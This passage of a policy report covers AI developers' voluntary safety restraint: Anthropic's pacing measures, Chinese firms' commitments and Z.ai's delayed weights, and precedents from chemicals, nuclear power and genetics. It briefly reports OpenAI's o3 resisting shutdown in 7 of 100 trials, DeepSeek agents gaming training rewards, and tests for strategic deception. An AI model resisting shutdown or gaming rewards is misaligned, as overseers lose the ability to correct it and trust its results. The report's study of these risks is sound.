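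The company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and had built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

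Another step directly addresses recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will use it only for safety and alignment work, not for research on making models more capable. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

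A waiting period limits how often a company can use each new model to help build the next, however fast the AI becomes. If the wait is 14 days, the company can complete at most 26 cycles a year. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, the maximum falls to between four and six. Developers currently take months to produce a new frontier model, so a two-week wait hardly slows them. It would matter much more if AI shortened the process to weeks, which is what Amodei fears. Older models can keep working during the wait, so progress would not stop.

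These steps come closer to restraint for its own sake than the summer's pauses did, but outsiders can't easily verify the main one. Only Anthropic knew that it had planned to begin pretraining in November. An embedded evaluator with access to its schedules could confirm this and check whether a shortage of computing power would have delayed the training anyway. Investors do not seem to have expected the steps to cost Anthropic much. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, though many things affect one morning's share price.

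Amodei also described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is honest, but it means a rival deciding whether to match them can't count on Anthropic to continue them.

### Why Amodei now wants a law

In June, Amodei explained that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly asked governments for modest measures, such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and better data on jobs, because nothing more had seemed politically possible. He thought Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had made the danger undeniable and that modest measures were no longer enough.

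By November he wanted frontier developers to assess a new model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. An agency would also set capability limits that a model could exceed only if its safety had improved to match, though he proposed no figures.

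He favors compulsion because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He compared AI with aviation and medicines, where companies must meet safety rules whatever their rivals do. He still believes in the race to the top and wrote that Anthropic's record supports it, but he no longer relies on it to reach every developer. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

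Compulsory evaluators would also help with the disputes at OpenAI. If a law specified which records an evaluator may see, OpenAI and METR would not need to negotiate over them, and a company that gave more access than its rivals would not be at a special disadvantage in protecting its secrets. The law would still have to protect those secrets, probably by letting evaluators show some evidence to a regulator but not the public.

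### How rivals and critics answered

OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Greg Brockman favoured standards that the companies agree among themselves and gave government no specific role, according to Diario TI. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay with the proposal. Such an agreement could work among a few companies that can check on one another, but it would not solve the problem of getting rivals to adopt the same norms.

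Amodei welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of using perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, which developers need before they can agree on a pace. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. But a model that predicts text only slightly better than its predecessor can still be much better at hacking, so perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for safeguards.

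Critics disagreed about whether Amodei had asked for too much or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, thought the plan gave dangerous power to regulators and would let the largest companies write rules that kept others out. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the proposed waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't approve models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. They argued that companies given such approval might carry on dangerously with official backing.

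Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice. He said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. In the essay, Amodei wanted states to remain largely free to adopt stricter rules and promised to make legislation a top priority. To find out which position Anthropic held, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill Amodei had described and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

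## Whether Chinese developers adopt Western safety norms

American opponents of a slowdown often argue, as Treasury Secretary Bessent did in September 2026, that Chinese developers would keep going anyway. Chinese companies have signed safety promises much like those of their Western rivals, and in August 2026 one of them delayed publishing a model's weights because the model was so good at hacking. But many of these companies publish little about their tests, and a think tank under a Chinese ministry drafted the promises that most of them signed.

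### What the companies signed

Zhipu, a Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese developer to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts three Chinese signatories, probably because it includes companies that joined after the summit.

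On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a separate set of commitments from the China AI Industry Alliance, a trade body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, drafted the text. The alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu among the first signatories, along with arms of two state-owned telephone companies. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Xiaomi were not on that list. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories.

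Singer found that the six-part Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul text, sometimes word for word. Both rely on red-teaming, in which specialists look for ways to make a model misbehave before users find them.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Red lines for severe risks, and the steps a company will take if a model reaches them | "Realistic safety risk baselines" that each company defines for itself, with no stated consequence |
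| Testing | Red-teaming to find severe threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Organisation | Structures inside the company to promote safety | A named leader and a specialised team |
| Openness | Disclosure of capabilities and limits to governments and the public | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
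| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Encryption, access controls, checks for poisoned training data, regular penetration tests |
| Open-source models | No specific provision | "Appropriate" safety measures |

The Chinese commitments fail the test of content because they set no capability threshold and include no promise to withhold a model. A signatory that found its new model could help a novice make a pathogen could still publish the weights and argue that it had complied, as long as it had a safety team, had tested the model and had mentioned the risk in its documentation. The word "appropriate" would be the only basis in the text for disputing that claim.

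Singer suggests that the text omits red lines because the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI after alarming investors with an earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both safety and security, so a company can satisfy much of the text with ordinary information security.

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, revises the 2024 text. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The revision adds commitments to cooperate internationally and to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", but it still has no thresholds. It also drops a line about studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents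 and robots, which weakens its coverage of loss of control.

### What they disclosed

CAICT followed up on the 2024 commitments by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, referring them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 practices between them, according to CAICT's research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025). The practices covered team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

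That is a better response than the Seoul commitments got in China, but companies averaged fewer than three practices each, which is far short of a safety framework. CAICT's examples show companies focusing on risk management and compliance. It praises Alibaba for managing risk throughout a product's life, and the compliance points it lists are personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. The disclosures are unaudited, though CAICT suggests that the industry could in future use tests to confirm them.

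CAICT already tests models itself. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2025 round that covered 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but anonymises most of the results. The 2018 facial recognition audits, by contrast, named companies, and Raji and Buolamwini thought that this made the companies improve. Developers have much less reason to fix poor results that are published without their names.

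Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety results with any release over the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in a 2026 column in Jewish World Review. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not a research priority. Several people at the conference blamed American chip export limits, which leave Chinese companies with less computing power for tests. The shortage may explain why companies test less, but it can't explain why they would withhold results, since publishing them takes almost no computing power.

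DeepSeek is the hardest company to judge. It documented no safety tests before it published the weights of its V3.2 model, but an anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release and doesn't tell outsiders. If so, the tests might lead DeepSeek to fix a dangerous model. But like Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude, they can't help establish a norm while rivals don't know about them.

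Chinese developers showed signs of more safety activity in the autumn of 2026. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for offensive hacking, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and that DeepSeek was working to stop its agents from gaming the rewards they train on. But anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model that summer, and Moonshot's curb can't restrict the copies that other people run themselves.

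### The Shanghai framework

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the framework requires developers to test for extreme risks before release.

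Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI also applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models and published the results. They looked at risks that Chinese evaluators had previously given little attention, including strategic deception by models and their potential to help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AISI, for some of this work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted how similar the risks and methods had become to those in American and British evaluations.

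The framework is strong evidence that Chinese scientists take these dangers seriously, but weak evidence about whether rivals adopt safety norms. Shanghai AI Lab does not compete with DeepSeek or Alibaba to sell the most capable models, so it can promise to hold back a dangerous model while giving up little revenue. Neither company is known to have adopted its framework.

Concordia AI has built a public monitoring platform that independently evaluates frontier models. In August 2026 it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform gives outsiders some information about companies that publish nothing, but it can test only models they have already released.

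### Whether the signatories broke their promises

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) claims that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. METR's count from December 2025 supports this, since none of the twelve published frameworks it counted came from a Chinese company. But a comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists Z.ai as having published a framework and begun to implement it. The two may use different definitions of a framework, or METR may have missed something Z.ai published. The institute also judges companies' progress partly from their own survey answers.

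The other accusation is that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from the "second round" of Chinese commitments in July 2025. It would be serious if DeepSeek had refused to renew its promise, but defenders of the Chinese companies reply that there was no second round to sign. They say the July document set out the Alliance's follow-up work, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

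The July text mostly supports the defenders. It names no companies as signatories, only the members of the research network, so DeepSeek's absence isn't evidence of its intentions. However, the text also restates the commitments with additions and describes them as a code of conduct, which makes it more than a work plan. Since CAICT intended to work with the existing signatories to put the code into practice, it would be useful to know whether DeepSeek accepts the new clauses on misuse.

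Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a Chinese company had broken the December 2024 promises. The promises require red-teaming but do not require companies to publish the results, so a developer that reports nothing may still have complied. The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check, which partly explains why critics have concentrated on it.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

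On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer delaying a release on safety grounds. Concordia AI called it a staged release, the term OpenAI used for its handling of GPT-2.

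Z.ai gave up very little, because it postponed only the weights and launched the model itself on schedule. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) described an update focused partly on cybersecurity, so Z.ai was advertising the same ability it was warning about. Z.ai also announced when it would release the weights before it had finished the extra tests. A fixed delay gives the developer time to find problems, but it leaves unclear which finding, if any, would have stopped publication.

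The benefit to defenders was correspondingly small. If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, publishing the weights at launch would have ended the defenders' head start after 129 days. The planned delay extended it to 143. Attackers with enough skill and computing power may not have needed to wait that long. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the model solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so attackers could have attempted something similar.

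Even so, the delay matters as a precedent. Z.ai's business depends partly on publishing weights quickly, yet it told its customers and competitors that hacking ability was a good enough reason to wait. Anthropic may have influenced that decision, since Mythos Preview had made restricted release famous four months earlier and Z.ai had belonged to the Seoul group since 2024. But Z.ai is not known to have credited anyone, and a company whose model is newly able to write exploits has its own reasons for caution, including the risk that its government will blame it for an attack. As with Anthropic and OpenAI, a common cause is at least as plausible as imitation.

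### Imitation, state direction and shared research

There is direct evidence that Western policies influenced the Chinese commitments, but through CAICT rather than from company to company. CAICT cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in its request to signatories. In its January 2026 report, which Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu helped with, it offered OpenAI's framework as an example of how to decide which risks are acceptable. It also told Chinese industry that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had voluntarily strengthened the safeguards on their most advanced models. However, CAICT wrongly described the second version of OpenAI's framework as covering persuasion, which OpenAI had removed.

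A Chinese ministry might well have organised some pledge without any Western example. In 2019 and 2020, years before Anthropic's policy, the Alliance's working groups drew up a self-discipline pledge that became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So in the first-mover reply's arithmetic, *q*₀ was high for some kind of pledge but lower for one that included red-teaming for frontier models. Seoul and the companies whose practices shaped it probably had some influence on the red-teaming part.

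State direction best explains why so many companies signed at once, including telephone companies far from the frontier. It also explains why developers spend most of their compliance effort on state requirements. Before offering a generative AI service in China, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to Asia Society, regulators still focus on whether a model's output follows the state's content rules and avoids politically sensitive topics. A company that fails to meet these rules can't launch, but few of them concern the catastrophes that Western frameworks address.

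That could change, because the state has been adding such dangers to its plans:

- In February 2025 the revised National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.
- The second version of a national AI safety framework, from 2025, warned that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, since it amounted to saying that assessment should be strengthened.
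- In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law for the first time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the new article on AI describes what the government will do, such as improving ethics guidelines and risk monitoring.
- In March 2026 a national standards group held its first meeting under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with vice-chairs from CAICT and a police research institute, among others. He called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

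A third version of the national framework followed in September 2026. If one of these standards became a condition of filing, Chinese developers would have to follow it whatever they thought of Anthropic. Restraint can spread through legislation in this way, and this may take fewer steps in China than in the United States because the filing system already exists.

Shared research explains similarities that neither companies nor officials planned. Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement in Shanghai in July 2025 calling for red lines on AI behaviour. In January 2025, Alibaba researchers published a paper on using debates between two strong models to help a weaker one supervise them, a problem that Western laboratories also study. CAICT's report describes Western experiments in some detail, including one by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being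 shut down in 7 of 100 trials. A Chinese engineer who reads this research may worry about the same dangers as an American engineer, even if neither's company set an example for the other.

Research alone has not led a Chinese company to hold a model back for long. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre. Of the two companies, only Z.ai is known to have held a model back.

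### Beijing and the calls to slow down

Chinese leaders were warning against an uncontrolled race well before Amodei's essay. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference about AI slipping out of control. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but cautions that he may not have meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. Speakers on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that Beijing had put the subject on its agenda but had not yet settled on a position.

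No Chinese developer is known to have matched the American pledges of September 2026 on pace or embedded evaluators, and Beijing is not known to have offered any limit on Chinese development in reply. Many Chinese experts had already questioned America's right to lead on AI safety. In May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported their complaint that China regulates AI through several agencies while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Others argued that if Washington was truly worried, it should start with rules at home. The White House accord does not fully address these objections because it is voluntary.

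The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least resumed talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Before they met again in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to put the pace of development on the agenda. The September summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and an agreement to hold another round of talks by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These measures let the governments exchange information but don't slow development in either country. The governments have not agreed on a name for the talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI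 cooperation* (2026).

The two countries also want different things from an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed one that would place some constraints on China's development of AI and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes that aim. Beijing has little reason to accept terms that preserve an American lead. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, McGuire himself doubts that China would keep a robust commitment. Asia Society thinks that proposals about hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons are more likely to succeed than proposals about AI escaping human control. Z.ai's delay fits that view, since it was a response to the risk of hacking.

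Sceptics also point to the talks under President Biden. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst said that Beijing had used them mainly to learn about the United States and had often sent diplomats with no technical knowledge of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) adds that leaders who endorse a dialogue will get "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models and define thresholds. China has people who can do this at Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The analyst proposed judging Beijing's seriousness by whether it sends experts like them.

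## What voluntary rules achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and genetics

No AI commitment made since 2018 has run for ten years, and outsiders have little data on how developers behave under them. Chemical companies, nuclear power operators and geneticists adopted voluntary rules decades earlier, and researchers have since studied the results. In all three fields a group agreed on the rules, so these cases are weak evidence on whether one company's example spreads, but much better evidence on whether a voluntary rule changes anything once rivals have adopted it.

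### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to pollution prevention.

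The codes required certain procedures but no particular results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did so in the programme's first decade. Competition law also limited how far rivals could punish one another.

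King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in Responsible Care. American law required larger plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

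Measured in pounds of chemicals, the companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with and improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A poor performer could join because membership made it look like its more careful competitors and would help it argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. This is an example of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

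The evidence that members did no better than non-members is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members still appeared to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. Meanwhile, the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members' progress would probably have judged the programme a success.

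Later research supports the result on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After adjusting for which kinds of company chose to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented either 0.66 or 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Even the lower figure implied savings of $180 million a year. So the programme probably did change some conduct. One possible reason is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while few people notice if one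 plant's routine emissions fall more slowly than another's.

From 2005 the association required companies, which had previously graded themselves, to obtain outside certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found none on emissions. An auditor can confirm that a company has the required procedures, but this does not make the procedures more effective.

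### What the companies gained

King later offered a different account of Responsible Care's purpose. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost these companies about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

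The improvement came from member companies' accidents doing less harm to other firms, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King suggest that outreach explains this. Members gave thousands of plant tours, explained their risks to local officials and coordinated their response when something went wrong. They did not measure this outreach directly, but if Barnett and King are right, the programme did not need to reduce the industry's pollution to repair its reputation. It may also have weakened members' reason to police one another, since a rival's accident now harmed them less.

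### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes as a private regulator funded by the industry. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, whose safety record the industry wanted to match. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the regulator against all of them. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," an idea that gave the political scientist Joseph Rees the title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

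INPO sends teams to inspect plants. Their reviews are harsh but private, which probably makes staff more willing to admit faults. INPO also gathers the companies' chief executives once a year. In a closed session, they see the plants ranked from best to worst performance, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive near the bottom has to face colleagues who understand what the ranking means and whose own businesses are at risk from the badly run plant.

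INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice shared a plant assessment with the NRC, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Some people in the industry give the regulator less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to the chief executives and the peer reviews, not to federal authority or penalties. The two explanations are compatible, because a threat that INPO seldom uses can still be the reason executives take a low ranking seriously.

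Insurance can add a financial penalty. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, whose evaluations might go to insurers as well as regulators (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). An insurer that sees such an evaluation can charge a careless operator more, even if no regulator acts. Without evaluations, insurers have to guess how risky each operator is. After Bhopal, chemical companies complained that insurers treated even harmless operations as if they were as dangerous as Union Carbide's plant.

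The performance data are encouraging but don't isolate INPO's effect. American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by 2010. This measures reliability, which often goes with safety but isn't the same thing. Every American nuclear station takes part in INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The watchdog group POGO wasn't convinced that the plants were safe. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), it counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding at 62 or more plants, and accused the NRC of failing to check that operators had made them.

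INPO has lasted, however. It wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), 47 years after the accident that led to its creation.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common laboratory bacterium might acquire genes that cause cancer and spread them to people. In 1974 a committee of leading molecular biologists under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked their colleagues to pause the most dangerous experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee also called for a conference and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* calls the pause "voluntary and widely accepted".

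The committee had made the request easy to accept. It covered only certain experiments, and the people making it worked in the field and would have to wait too. The conference was less than a year away, so a laboratory that complied expected to lose only months. The NIH set up its advisory committee that October, so researchers could see that their main funder was already preparing rules.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines that let most of the work resume with precautions. The NIH issued its own guidelines in 1976. Because the federal government paid for most of this research, a university laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants. The purely voluntary period therefore lasted about two years. The NIH relaxed its rules quickly in the early 1980s, and the episode probably delayed the research by two or three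 years at most.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) cites the history of these guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists designed the rules but relied on a funder to enforce them.

Most of those at Asilomar also thought they had little money at stake. But Stanford and the University of California were seeking a patent on the basic technique, which would earn about $255 million over its term. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts that one person who knew about the patent kept quiet because the news would probably have wrecked the meeting. Participants who learned of it might have suspected the universities of wanting any rules that would end the pause. The participants trusted one another partly because they did not know how valuable the work was.

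### Conditions under which voluntary rules bind

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since listed what effective programmes have in common: pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The three older cases also differ in how many organisations took part, how far one member's accident hurt the others, and how much compliance cost. The table adds frontier AI developers for comparison.

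| | Responsible Care | INPO | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Private peer review of plants | Oversight by the NIH after the pause | Mostly self-assessment, with a few embedded evaluators |
| Penalty | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | A low ranking before other chief executives; possible shutdown by the regulator | Risk of losing federal grants | Bad publicity; fines under California's law |
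| Participants | About 180 companies | Every American nuclear operator | Mostly university laboratories with federal funding | A few leading companies, with others close behind in several countries |
| Damage from one member's accident | Shared, but less so after 1989 | Shared and severe | Shared, since an accident could have brought strict laws | Partly shared |
| Commercial cost | Moderate | Low, since reliable plants earn more | Low for most researchers, as far as they knew | Potentially the loss of a lead |

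The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the closest match for the AI safety frameworks of 2023 to 2025. Like its codes, many of the frameworks describe procedures and let the company decide how much safety those procedures must deliver. Few provide for standard outside audits. But King and Lenox could expose the gap between policy and practice in chemicals only because the law made members and non-members report the same emissions, and AI has no equivalent measure. The incident reports that California and New York require may eventually help, but they will record failures and not near misses.

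Certification did not improve the chemical industry's results, which is also a reason to be cautious about relying on the auditors in the White House accord. Embedded evaluators who examine training runs and unfinished models are more like INPO's inspectors, who look at how a plant operates.

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that only a few companies are involved and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. Amodei appealed to this shared interest when he urged every developer to treat the Hugging Face break-in as its own. Larger companies have more to lose when an industry's reputation suffers, so they may act even if smaller ones don't. King and Lenox found that large and well-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, though joining did not make them cleaner.

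But nuclear operators faced little competition because government regulated their business, and a safer plant usually sold more electricity. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, and it may gain customers from a rival's accident. It also has more secrets to protect. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised similar doubts about copying INPO in oil drilling, which has more companies and more varied methods, and where companies worry about exposing proprietary information and could break competition law by acting together. Above all, no American agency yet has routine power to shut down a dangerous AI system, as the NRC has with reactors, and none could shut down a system in China.

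AI companies could still adopt INPO's confidential ranking with little effort. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If more developers gave it access, METR could show chief executives how their companies' safety practices compare without publishing any company's secrets. That would put pressure on companies with weaker practices, though their executives could ignore it more easily than nuclear power executives can.

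The pause on recombinant DNA research resembles the delayed release of GPT-2 more than it resembles the AI industry of 2026. In both cases, researchers with little to sell agreed to a short wait. Geneticists then became subject to enforceable rules because one government funded most of their work and wanted them to be careful. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer to demand that Anthropic remove its limits.
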